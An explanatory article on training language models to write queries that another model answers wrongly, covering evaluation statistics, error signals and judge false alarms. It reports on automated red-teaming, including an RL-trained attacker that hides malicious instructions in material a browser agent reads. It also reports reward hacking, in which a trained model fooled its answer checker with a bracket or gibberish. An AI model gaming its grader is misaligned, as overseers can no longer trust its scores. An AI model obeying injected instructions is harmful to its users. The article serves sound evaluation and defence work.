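# Training a model to write test queries that another model gets wrong

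## What a trained query generator is and what it is used for

A trained query generator is a language model trained to write test queries that another language model, the target, answers wrongly. A query is any input to the target, such as a question, an instruction or a turn in a conversation. Developers run each query through the target, score the response and use the score as a reward to train the generator, which shifts it towards queries that this particular target tends to get wrong. The technique overlaps with automated red-teaming, which uses models to search for inputs that cause harmful or unwanted behaviour, but it works just as well for finding ordinary mistakes in arithmetic or reading.

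### Why random questions find few failures

The obvious way to test a model is to sample the questions people really ask and count the wrong answers, but this only works when wrong answers are common. If a model fails once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 random queries has a 99% chance of finding no failures. With a failure rate of ε, the chance that n random queries all pass is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about 3/ε queries, or 300,000 in this case. Estimating the rate precisely takes far more queries. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million.

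Such rare failures matter because deployed models process billions of queries a day, while test sets usually hold only hundreds or thousands (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). At one failure in 100,000, a billion queries contain 10,000 failures. Fixed benchmarks also stop distinguishing between good models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, meaning that the differences between the top models were within measurement noise. Benchmarks that kept their test questions secret were not clearly less saturated, though only four of the 60 did so.

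The clearest early demonstration that searching for failures beats random sampling comes from outside language models. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested agents trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to drive a simulated car and to keep a simulated human body standing. The median standing agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding one fall, more than the agent's entire training. The paper instead trained a predictor of failure on records of earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often, and ran tests only from the starting positions the predictor rated most dangerous. In the median case, this method found failures with 198 times fewer episodes for driving and 3,100 times fewer for standing. It had the advantage that the simulator detected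 falls unambiguously and the old failures resembled the new ones, conditions that may not hold for language.

There is some reason to expect the same benefit with language models, though, because their failures also cluster. Kim and colleagues took school mathematics problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and ran three small models on about 100,000 filled-in versions of each problem. In one juggling problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. A tester who has noticed such a pattern can test that value directly instead of waiting for it to come up at random.

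### The formal picture

Write f for the target, x for a query and L(x) for the loss, a number that says how wrong f's response to x is. In the simplest case a wrong response counts 1 and a right one 0. Most models answer with some randomness, so L(x) is then the probability that f gets x wrong. The ordinary distribution p(x) is the mix of queries the target meets in real use. The average error is

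$$E_p[L] = \sum_x p(x)\,L(x).$$

The generator is a second distribution over queries, g(x), and training raises

$$E_g[L] = \sum_x g(x)\,L(x).$$

The two expressions have the same target and loss and differ only in the weights. The second does not contain p, so it does not require the generator to write queries that anybody asks. If the target gets 90% of the generator's queries wrong, we still know almost nothing about its error rate in ordinary use.

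For example, suppose ordinary queries come in kinds A, B and C, and a fourth kind, D, consists of flawed queries, such as a problem missing a necessary figure or a question whose reference answer is wrong. Nobody sends D queries in real use, and the scoring always marks answers to them as wrong.

| Kind | Share of ordinary use | Error rate | Errors per 1,000 ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 18 |
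| B | 9% | 10% | 9 |
| C | 1% | 60% | 6 |
| D (flawed) | 0% | always scored as an error | 0 |

The average error is 3.3%. Random testing finds one failure of kind C every 167 queries on average. A generator that writes only C queries finds one about every 1.7 queries, and its E_g[L] is 60%.

A generator can score higher than 60%, however. Nobody has access to the true loss, so training instead raises an error signal, a measured score that stands in for it. This signal comes from a reference answer, a program, a classifier or a judge (a model that decides whether a response is a failure). Kind D scores 100% on it, so a generator under no other constraint does best by writing flawed queries, from which nobody learns anything. *Ask-E* (2026), an experiment in training a small model to write mathematics questions of suitable difficulty, seems to have run into a mild form of this problem. Its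 reward worked better when it favoured questions that were too easy over questions that were too hard, and the suggested reason is that unclear questions tend to be labelled "too hard".

The ordinary distribution also depends on the user. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) builds on traditional software engineering, where the probability of failure combines how often each demand arises with a procedure for recognising failures. Someone whose work is 50% kind A, 30% kind B and 20% kind C meets errors 16% of the time, while everyone else meets them 3.3% of the time with the same target. A model's error rate therefore applies to a particular mix of queries, and a generator that exposes errors on kind C may matter a great deal to a few users and very little to the rest.

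### Three uses with different requirements

People use hard queries to discover failures, measure reliability and produce training data. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early study of red-teaming by people, had much the same goals in trying to "discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs. One generator can serve all three purposes, but a generator that is excellent for one may be useless for another.

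Discovery is the least demanding use of a query generator, because a single valid failure is a success and how common it is doesn't matter. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a recent example, uses reinforcement learning to train a questioner that writes several questions about each image, each conditioned on the earlier ones so that they probe different things. This conditioning is needed because searching only for failures does not reward variety. Uesato and colleagues noted that the quickest way to find one failure is to run the target repeatedly on the single input most likely to make it fail.

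The same behaviour ruins a generator for measurement. The goal is now to estimate E_p[L], so the tests have to include every kind of failure, even the dull ones. Uesato and colleagues also derived the best way to spread a fixed number of tests for this purpose, which is to draw each query with probability proportional to p(x)√L(x) and then correct the result for the skew. In the example, this rule sends about 78% of the tests to kind A, 17% to B, 5% to C and none to D. A generator built for discovery would send them all to C or, worse, to D. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes, in the current literature, methods that estimate how often rare behaviour occurs from red-teaming methods that seek to elicit or amplify it.

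OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common once a new model was in use. One replayed ordinary past conversations with the new model, and the other used prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Where the rate in real use changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the ordinary conversations gave the right direction 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, little better than chance. The comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material, so the exact figures warrant some caution, but the gap is wide. The paper also acknowledges that ordinary traffic has the same weakness as random testing, since a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show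 up in a simulation of 1 million.

A trained generator can, to some extent, both find errors and help estimate how often they occur. Kim and colleagues trained a simple generator, a table of probabilities for filling in the blanks of a mathematics problem, to favour values that caused errors. Because they knew exactly how far they had skewed the sample, they could correct for it when estimating the error rate. In the best case, they matched the precision of random testing with 156 times fewer runs of the model. Using templates helped because it let them calculate each query's original probability, p(x), which nobody can do for everything people type into a chatbot.

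Training data is the most demanding use, since each query needs a correct response to learn from as well as a wrong one to learn against. It also requires deciding which kinds of query to focus on. In the example, removing every error on kind C lowers the average error rate from 3.3% to 2.7%, while halving the error rate on kind A, from 2% to 1%, lowers it to 2.4%. A generator rewarded for high loss still concentrates the training on C. That may be right if errors on C are more serious, or if practice on C also makes the target better at A. This effect, called transfer, has to be tested separately.

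### Four ways to get hard queries

Training a generator is the most elaborate of four ways to obtain hard queries, and the other three are often good enough.

The simplest method is to filter a pool of existing queries, keeping those on which the target scores worst or is predicted to. Uesato and colleagues' method is of this type, because their predictor chose among existing starting positions. Real queries are unlikely to be unnatural. But a pool of 10,000 ordinary queries holds only about 100 of kind C, and filtering cannot produce a query that nobody has asked. If the pool contains mislabelled items, filtering does not remove kind D either.

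People can also write queries by trying them on a model and revising them until the model fails. They are imaginative and can usually tell a hard question from a flawed one, but their time is expensive.

A third way is to ask a language model for difficult queries without training it on the results. Jones and colleagues prompted a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for queries that might draw out instructions for making dangerous substances, and sampled 100,000 queries from a single prompt. A program can also search for better queries by varying the ones that came closest to working. Neither method changes the model that writes the queries, so what one search finds carries over to the next only through a better prompt.

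After each batch of queries, training updates the generator's parameters to make the successful kinds of query more probable. The finished generator can then write new queries without repeating the search. However, it also learns any faults in the signal used to identify the other model's errors. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried methods ranging from prompting to reinforcement learning, and found that some produced more varied test cases and others more difficult ones.

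### From quiz writers to trained generators

Modern work on the subject began with people writing the queries. In 2019 Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, in *Trick Me If You Can*, recruited enthusiasts of Quizbowl, a trivia contest in which each question moves from obscure clues to easy ones and players may interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The writers used an interface that showed a computer's current guesses and highlighted the words that led to them. If a composer's name led the computer to the answer, the writer could describe the person instead. The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions.

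The questions were hard for machines in particular. One neural model that the question writers had not targeted fell from 54.1% accuracy on regular questions to 32.4% on the first batch. Human players answered 89.7% of a sample correctly, against 84.2% of standard championship questions, and buzzed in earlier. The best Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of human experts 475 to 200 on regular questions, but lost 300 to 30 to a comparable team on the new ones. The human results matter as much as the fall in accuracy because they rule out the explanation that the questions were simply bad. Questions written against a text-retrieval system also fooled the neural models, but questions written against a neural model had little effect on the retrieval system, so some hard queries expose a general weakness and others only a quirk of the model they target.

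Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, repeated the exercise over three rounds. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a given passage, contradicts it or does neither. In each round, a paid writer composed statements until the model got one wrong or the attempts ran out, and other people checked the label. Between rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on the collected data.

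As the models improved, the writers' job got harder. Checked errors fell from 18.3% of examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second, while the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4 and the time per checked error from 199 seconds to 355. The third round added new types of text and looked slightly easier overall, but on Wikipedia passages, the only source in the earlier rounds, the error rate fell again, to 6.9%. Before checking, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of all examples, but other people confirmed errors in only 9.5% of all examples. About half of the apparent failures were therefore not confirmed, even with human writers, which shows that kind D occurs in practice.

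Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, built a public web platform where people write examples meant to fool a model. Human-checked model error rates on its four initial tasks ranged from 33% to 44%. They argued that for systems in critical settings, the average case is much less interesting than the worst case. That is reasonable when the goal is to find failures, but not when it is to estimate how often a product goes wrong. They also conceded several objections, including that text written to fool a model may be unnatural and that writers may fixate on the weaknesses of the particular model they are given. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets of the same type, and they expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool.

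Rising cost was the main argument for automation, but in 2019 the tools were not good enough. When Wallace and colleagues tried an automatic paraphrasing system on Quizbowl questions, only 3% of its output was valid. Better language models changed that within a few years. *Dynatask* (2022), which presents a tool for setting up new tasks on the Dynabench platform, lists projects that generated adversarial questions by machine or gave human writers a generative assistant. Perez and colleagues justified their automatic method by the cost of paid testers, which limited the number and variety of failures they found. Larger models added to the difficulty. In Anthropic's study, which collected 38,961 attacks, models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) also describes open-ended exploration by people as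 "expensive and difficult to scale", and presents an investigator model trained to do the work.

Developers now train such models to test products in daily use. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to get past the defences of the company's browser agent by hiding malicious instructions in material the agent reads. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, a later OpenAI attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, and OpenAI trains its new models on the results.

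## Deciding what counts as an error

A generator learns only from the score each query receives, so the error signal determines which errors it will find. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that a generator rewarded by a general content-safety classifier may produce only queries that elicit profanity, even though the classifier can recognise many other faults. Each type of signal also makes its own mistakes, and training can reward the generator for queries that trigger them.

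### Ways to score a response

The simplest way to detect an error is to have a program compare the target's final answer with a known reference answer. This works for arithmetic, multiple choice and other questions with one short answer, but it fails when a correct answer is written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular matching programs on a reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and as many as 22% on one difficult dataset. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models. A generator would be rewarded for each correct answer the program rejects, so it could do well by asking questions whose answers can take many forms.

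When no single response is right, a program can still test for a property, such as by running code that the target wrote or searching a response for secret text. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, train a generator against the safeguards of a financial-services system and detect leaked instructions by looking for eight-word sequences from known prompts. The risk is that the property doesn't match the fault it is meant to indicate. In early experiments on malware, Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded a generator whenever pattern-matching software found code in the response. One of the successes they show is a basic network-monitoring script with legal warnings. Training on such detectors led to simpler attacks and more reward hacking (raising the score without achieving the goal) than they later saw with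 a model as judge.

A trained classifier is a model fitted to examples that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It is fast and can recognise faults that no simple pattern captures, such as threats, but people must first collect examples of the fault. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that most content-safety datasets contain few or no cases of malware or data theft, so classifiers trained on them will probably miss both. Classifiers can also misjudge responses unlike their training data, which attacks tend to produce.

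A judge with a written rubric needs no labelled examples. Developers describe the fault, and a general-purpose language model decides whether the response fits the description. But the judge may not follow the description. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they mostly kept to their own built-in boundary between safe and unsafe, even when the instructions defined safety differently. If a company has unusually strict rules, the judge may therefore apply its own boundary instead of those rules.

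In specialist fields, a stronger model can stand in for the missing answer key. Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs*, give an expert model and the target the same documents C and the same question x, and another model rates how much the two answers differ:

$$\text{score}(x) = d\big(f_{\text{expert}}(C,x),\; f_{\text{target}}(C,x)\big).$$

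This score treats the expert as correct, so it is high when the expert is wrong and the target is right, and close to zero when both make the same mistake.

When there is no source of correct answers, developers can ask the target the same question several times, or in several wordings, and count contradictions. If a question has only one correct answer, a contradiction means that at least one of the target's answers is wrong. But agreement is only weak evidence that the answers are right. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about videos, compared 7,420 sets of eight answers with labels computed by running code. In 14.8% of the sets, all eight answers agreed on a wrong option, so counting contradictions would have missed the error.

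### How false alarms turn into reward

Let M(x) be the probability that the judge marks the response to query x as an error. Write a(x) for the judge's false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags a correct response, and m(x) for its miss rate, the chance that it passes a wrong one. Then

$$M(x) = L(x) + \big(1 - L(x)\big)\,a(x) - L(x)\,m(x).$$

Measured error is true error plus false alarms minus misses. Training raises the average of M(x) over the generator's queries, and false alarms raise that average just as real errors do. The generator gets no reward for real errors that the judge misses, so training also steers it away from them.

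Suppose a judge catches every error but also flags 3% of correct responses. The target in the earlier example gets 3.3% of ordinary queries wrong, so 10,000 random queries produce 330 real errors and 9,670 correct responses, of which the judge flags 290. The measured error rate is 6.2%, nearly twice the true one. If we keep only the 620 flagged queries, 47% of them are false alarms. That share grows as the target improves. With a true error rate of 0.1%, the same number of queries produces ten real errors and about 300 false alarms, so 97% of the flags are wrong.

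A trained generator can do more damage than this, because false alarms are rarely spread evenly. Suppose they all come from one type of query that makes up 4% of ordinary use, and that the judge flags 75% of the correct responses to it. The overall false-alarm rate is still about 3%. But a generator that writes only this type of query scores 75% even if the target answers every one correctly. It would score only 60% by writing queries of kind C, the target's real weak spot, so training favours the false alarms. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges that a generator trained with its method can get credit for weaknesses in the grader instead of the target.

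Huang and colleagues found that a model trained to answer questions learned to exploit its judge by getting wrong answers accepted. A model trained to write questions would instead be rewarded when the judge rejects right answers. They fine-tuned a small model to check answers, and it was more accurate than the original version on a fixed test. After about 450 training steps, the reward from this checker rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The answering model had learned to reply with a single bracket or a string of gibberish, which the checker accepted. The original version did not have this problem in training, so the fine-tuned checker's higher accuracy on the fixed test did not mean it was harder to exploit.

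Some judges were more reliable. A checker that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's reward throughout training. Using a larger model helped less consistently. When Huang and colleagues tested two 72-billion-parameter models on 13 types of junk answer, the general-purpose model accepted 1.2% on average and the one specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0%.

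### How reliable model judges are on hard responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured false alarms in the setting that matters here. The researchers ran five attack methods against four open models, collected responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful (the paper accidentally swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). False alarms made up the other 78% of the flags, compared with 47% in the worked example.

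They then tested four other safety judges on a balanced set of 2,746 of these responses, and the judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. One classifier scored 45% on one model's responses to undisguised harmful requests and 58% on another's. These figures do not apply to model responses in general, because the first judge had already removed the clear refusals, which are easy to classify. But a generator's reward depends on the cases that remain. All four judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

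The errors also changed which attack looked best. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Two independent judges that each have a 3% false-alarm rate would both flag a correct response 0.09% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, though, nearly all the judges sometimes made the same wrong call. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% on responses that all the other judges had misclassified.

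A judge's false alarms can follow a pattern simple enough for a generator to learn. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process audio, compared a judge's verdicts with blind human labels on 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 responses as harmful and missed three that were. In all 43, the model had refused the request and then explained the danger or suggested something safer. A generator rewarded by this judge could score well by writing queries that prompt long, helpful refusals.

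Reliability also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Liu and colleagues found that a much more capable judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, also made mistakes in finance. From the attacks that Opus judged to have broken a particular policy, they picked out 274 where its explanation suggested that something else had gone wrong. One of the researchers checked these by hand and found that none had achieved its goal. Because the researchers chose suspicious cases, this result does not give Opus's error rate.

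A specialised decision model called Jev rejected 223 of the 274. This is limited evidence of Jev's accuracy, because a model that rejected everything would have rejected all 274, and in the wider data Jev failed to flag about a third of the responses that Opus counted as violations. The same system handles broken tests more simply. It counts an empty response or an unreadable verdict as a failed attack and then drops it from training, so the generator cannot benefit from crashing the software.

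### When the generator must also supply the answer

Unlike old questions, questions that a generator has just written have no reference answers. If the generator also writes the answer and gets it wrong, the result is a flawed query of kind D, which earns the full reward.

One workaround is to sample several answers from a model and treat the most common one as correct. *R-Zero* (2025) does this while training a problem-writing model and a problem-solving model together. But majority answers become less reliable as the questions get harder. According to VentureBeat, the accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers fell from 79% in the first round of training to 63% in the third. In *Tempo-Zero*'s data, a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer 52.5% of the time. Voting also fails on the most useful queries, since a question that the model always gets wrong never produces a correct majority.

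Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, instead make the generator submit a question x together with an answer y, and give no reward unless a separate verifier accepts the pair:

$$R(x,y) = V(x,y)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Acc}(x,y)\big).$$

Here V is 1 if the verifier accepts the pair and 0 otherwise, and Acc is the share of the target's attempts that match y. The main test used integrals, which can be very hard to work out but are easy to check. Software differentiates the proposed answer and compares the result with the original function.

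The share of generated pairs that were valid rose from 30.6% to 65.2% over the first 50 training steps, but the valid problems became slightly easier for the target. They became harder only after that. By step 200, 75.5% of the pairs were valid and the target's success rate on them was 17.6%. By the third round of training, 8.7% of all candidates were valid problems that the target never solved, so a majority vote could not have labelled them correctly. For mathematics in general, Lai and colleagues had to use a model as the verifier, so the verifier's mistakes could again affect the reward.

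Few tasks have such a convenient check, but developers can often build the query backwards from a known answer. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a solved problem, hides one of its numbers, states the old answer as a fact and asks for the hidden number. For example, "Ana buys four notebooks at $3 each; what does she pay?" becomes "Ana pays $12 for notebooks at $3 each; how many does she buy?" The new problem may have several answers or give the hidden number away, so another model tries to solve it, and the method keeps the problem only if that model's answer matches the hidden number.

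That check also discards any problem the checking model cannot solve, which is a drawback when the aim is to find hard queries. Reversing problems also did not reliably make them harder. Reversing one year's problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 56.8% to 37.5%, but reversing the next year's problems raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 4.6% to 36.8%.

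The same approach works outside school mathematics. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a trusted program, writes a problem that the program solves, and checks that a new solution gives the same result. For factual questions, the generator in *WIST* (2026) writes a question and answer from a document that the answering model does not see. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) uses chains of linked facts, which made unanswerable questions less likely as difficulty rose. The answers in these last two papers can be wrong if the source is wrong or the generator misreads it.

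Agreement among several solvers can establish an answer if there is independent reason to trust them. *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that generate inputs for testing competition code. It counts an input as valid only if at least five known-correct programs run on it without crashing or timing out and all give the same output. People wrote these programs, and each had already passed every test on a competition website. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than a majority vote among eight answers from one model, which may all contain the same misconception.

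Models can be better at checking a worked solution than at producing one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then check their own solutions step by step. Judged against human labels, each model was right more often when checking steps than when writing them. This is a reason to have the generator supply its working as well as its final answer.

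People still need to review a random sample of the flagged responses. If reviewers confirm 53 out of 100, the share of all flagged responses that are real errors is probably within ten percentage points of 53%. To correct the measured error rate for false alarms, multiply it by this share. In the worked example, 53% of 6.2% gives the true rate of 3.3%. Reviewers should take new samples as training continues, because the false-alarm rate changes as the generator's queries change. They also need to review some unflagged responses to find missed errors.

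### Matching the signal to the task

Liu and colleagues use a different scorer for each goal. For example, to find harmless requests that the system wrongly refuses, they only need to detect refusals, which doesn't require a judge. The table extends this approach to the main types of task.

| Task | Error signal | Likely source of false errors | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a short answer | Reference answer and matching program | Correct answers in an unusual form | Second check of rejected answers by a model |
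| New mathematics problems | Generator's own answer, once a verifier accepts it | Wrong answer key | Symbolic check, or building the problem backwards |
| Programming | Running the code on tests | Invalid inputs or wrong expected outputs | Agreement among several known-correct programs |
| Leaks of secret text | Exact or pattern matching | Harmless text that matches | Human review of matches |
| Facts in documents | Answer taken from the source | Misread or ambiguous source | Separate check of question and answer against the source |
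| Common types of harmful content | Trained classifier | Refusals that discuss the danger | Human review of flagged responses |
| Rules specific to one organisation | Judge with a written rubric | Faults unrelated to the rule | Human labels for that rule |
| Specialist interpretation | Comparison with a stronger model | Mistakes by the stronger model | Review by a specialist |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Refusal detector | Requests that deserve refusal | Human check that the requests are harmless |
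| Questions with no known answer | Disagreement among samples or paraphrases | Questions with several good answers | Human review before counting an error |

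## Selecting high-loss queries from an existing pool

Once developers can score a response, they can filter an existing collection, such as logged conversations or an old benchmark, for its hardest items. Many of the items that look hardest are flawed or impossible to learn from, the same problem that arises when a generator exploits its reward.

### Active learning and three ways to score a pool

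Active learning is a method for choosing which examples to label when examples are plentiful and labels are expensive. Developers train a model on a small labelled set, score every item in a large unlabelled pool, pay people to label the highest-scoring batch, add it to the training data and train again. Developers can use the same scores to pick test queries, for which the main expense is running the target model and checking its responses.

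Uncertainty sampling picks the items on which the model is least sure of its answer. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, lists three common versions. Write p(y|x) for the probability the model gives to answer y, and y₁ and y₂ for its two most probable answers. The scores are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{least confidence:}\quad & 1 - p(y_1|x)\\
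\text{margin:}\quad & p(y_2|x) - p(y_1|x)\\
\text{entropy:}\quad & -\textstyle\sum_y p(y|x)\log p(y|x)
\end{aligned}$$

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, and these formulas would count that variation as uncertainty. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) therefore uses semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before computing entropy. None of these scores needs a reference answer, but they all miss confident mistakes. If the target assigns 98% probability to a wrong answer, its least-confidence score is only 0.02.

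Sampling in proportion to loss catches such mistakes. For a yes-or-no question, let y be 1 if the correct answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let p(x) be the probability the model gives to yes. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Loss and Uncertainty-based Active Learning Algorithms*, analyse a rule that selects each item with probability

$$\pi(x,y) = \omega\,|y - p(x)|, \qquad 0 < \omega \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

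An item the model gets wrong with 98% confidence is 49 times as likely to be selected as one it gets right with 98% confidence. The loss depends on the label y, which is unknown before labelling, so in practice a separate model has to estimate the loss. Meta uses this kind of selection at scale to train classifiers that detect violations of its rules.

Haimovich and colleagues also proved that loss-based selection can reduce the average loss in proportion to 1/n after n items, while labelling only about √n of them, up to a constant. But the proof assumes that a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, with a margin. Real pools contain mislabelled and ambiguous items, which break that assumption.

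A third option is to train a small model to predict the loss. Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, attached a module to an image model that reads its internal activations and outputs one number, the predicted loss. They trained it on labelled images, for which the real loss is known, and then used it to rank unlabelled ones. Training it to match the real loss directly worked badly, because losses shrink as the image model improves and the module mostly learned to follow that trend. Instead, they trained it on pairs. If image i has a higher real loss than image j, the penalty is

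$$\max\big(0,\; \xi - (\hat{l}_i - \hat{l}_j)\big),$$

where the hats mark predicted losses. The penalty disappears only when the module scores image i higher by at least the margin ξ.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, selecting images by predicted loss led to 91.0% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for entropy and 87.6% for random selection, so entropy gave most of the benefit without any extra training. Predicted loss had a clearer advantage in locating people's joints in photographs. Its correlation with the real loss was 0.68, against 0.45 for entropy. Yoo and Kweon acknowledge that their score ignores diversity. The top-ranked images in a large pool tend to resemble one another, so on CIFAR-10 Yoo and Kweon ranked only a random 10,000 images in each round. Uesato and colleagues' predictor of simulated crashes and falls works on a similar principle.

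### Why the highest losses often come from bad items

A wrong reference answer can produce a higher loss than a hard question does. A common measure of loss is −log p(y|x), where y is the reference answer to question x. If the target gives the correct answer to a hard question a probability of 30%, the loss is 1.2. If an easy question has a wrong reference answer, the target may give 99% to the true answer, which leaves at most 1% for the reference answer and makes the loss at least 4.6. Mislabelled items therefore rank higher when the target is better.

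In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) corrupted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, and trained a classifier on only the highest-loss tenth of each random batch. Its final accuracy was 4%, compared with 50% for random selection. With clean labels, selecting by loss raised final accuracy from 87% to 90% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 54% to 42% on CIFAR-100, so bad labels are not the only problem.

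The same thing happens with current coding models. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks in which a model repairs software and hidden tests check the result. In 20.7% of the groups of attempts during training, every attempt failed, and 68.8% of those groups came from tasks whose tests wrongly reject correct solutions. But most of the rejected attempts on these flawed tasks were probably still wrong, since only 19.5% of them passed when the researchers removed the faulty checks and reran the tests.

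Loss alone cannot separate hard items from mislabelled ones, but tracking the model's confidence during training may help. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) found that some correctly labelled images have the same high loss as mislabelled ones early in training, but that the model's confidence then changes differently for the two groups.

### Collective outliers

Some correctly labelled items are useless for training because the target cannot learn them. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active-learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. The tests used five models and four datasets, with pools of 4,000 to 900,000 questions. The methods gave little or no advantage over random selection and sometimes did worse.

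To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on a whole pool and recorded its average confidence in the right answer to each question and how much that confidence varied during training. For 25–30% of the questions both numbers were low, meaning the model started out wrong and never improved. Labelling errors were too rare to explain this. They then read 100 of these questions from each of two datasets, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. In one dataset, the questions required reading text in the image or knowing something the image didn't show. In the other, the questions required several steps of reasoning or were underspecified, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things. They call these groups collective outliers, because a single question may look normal while the group as a whole differs from the rest of the data.

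Uncertainty methods favoured the impossible questions because the models stayed unsure of them, and a method designed to pick varied examples favoured them because they were unlike the data already labelled. Both moved on to easier questions only as the impossible ones ran out. After the researchers removed half the pool, mostly outliers, active learning used labels two to three times as efficiently as random selection. Removing 25% or 10% helped less. These results are good evidence that selecting outliers had made active learning less efficient, but removing them this way isn't a practical remedy, because identifying them required labels for the entire pool.

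Whether these selections were a mistake depends on their purpose. They are useful for finding weaknesses, because they show that the target cannot read text in images. Paying for thousands more such questions to train the same model would be a waste, although a newer model that can read text in images might learn from them.

### Reducible holdout loss

Mindermann and colleagues' remedy for noisy data was to subtract the part of the loss that training on similar data would not remove. They set aside a held-out dataset from the same source and train a separate model on it, which can be small and fairly inaccurate. Each candidate's score is

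$$L[y|x; D_t] - L[y|x; D_{ho}],$$

where the first term is the current model's loss after training on data D_t, and the second is the loss of the model trained on the held-out data D_ho. They call the difference the reducible holdout loss. If the held-out model predicts the recorded answer without having seen the item, the answer follows from patterns in the data and the current model can probably learn it. If both models do badly, the answer may be wrong or the item may be unlike anything else in the data.

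The formula approximately identifies the item that would most reduce the loss on the held-out data if the model trained on it now. Finding that item exactly would require a separate training run for every candidate. Bayes' rule turns the problem into a comparison with a model trained on both the training data and the held-out data. Mindermann and colleagues replace that model with one trained only on the held-out data, which they need to train just once.

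Suppose the pool contains three items, and the two models give the following probabilities to each recorded answer.

| Item | Current model | Held-out model | Plain loss | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 4% | 5% | 3.22 | 3.00 | 0.22 |
| Already learned | 98% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Learnable | 20% | 80% | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.39 |

Plain loss selects the item with the wrong answer. Reducible loss selects the learnable one.

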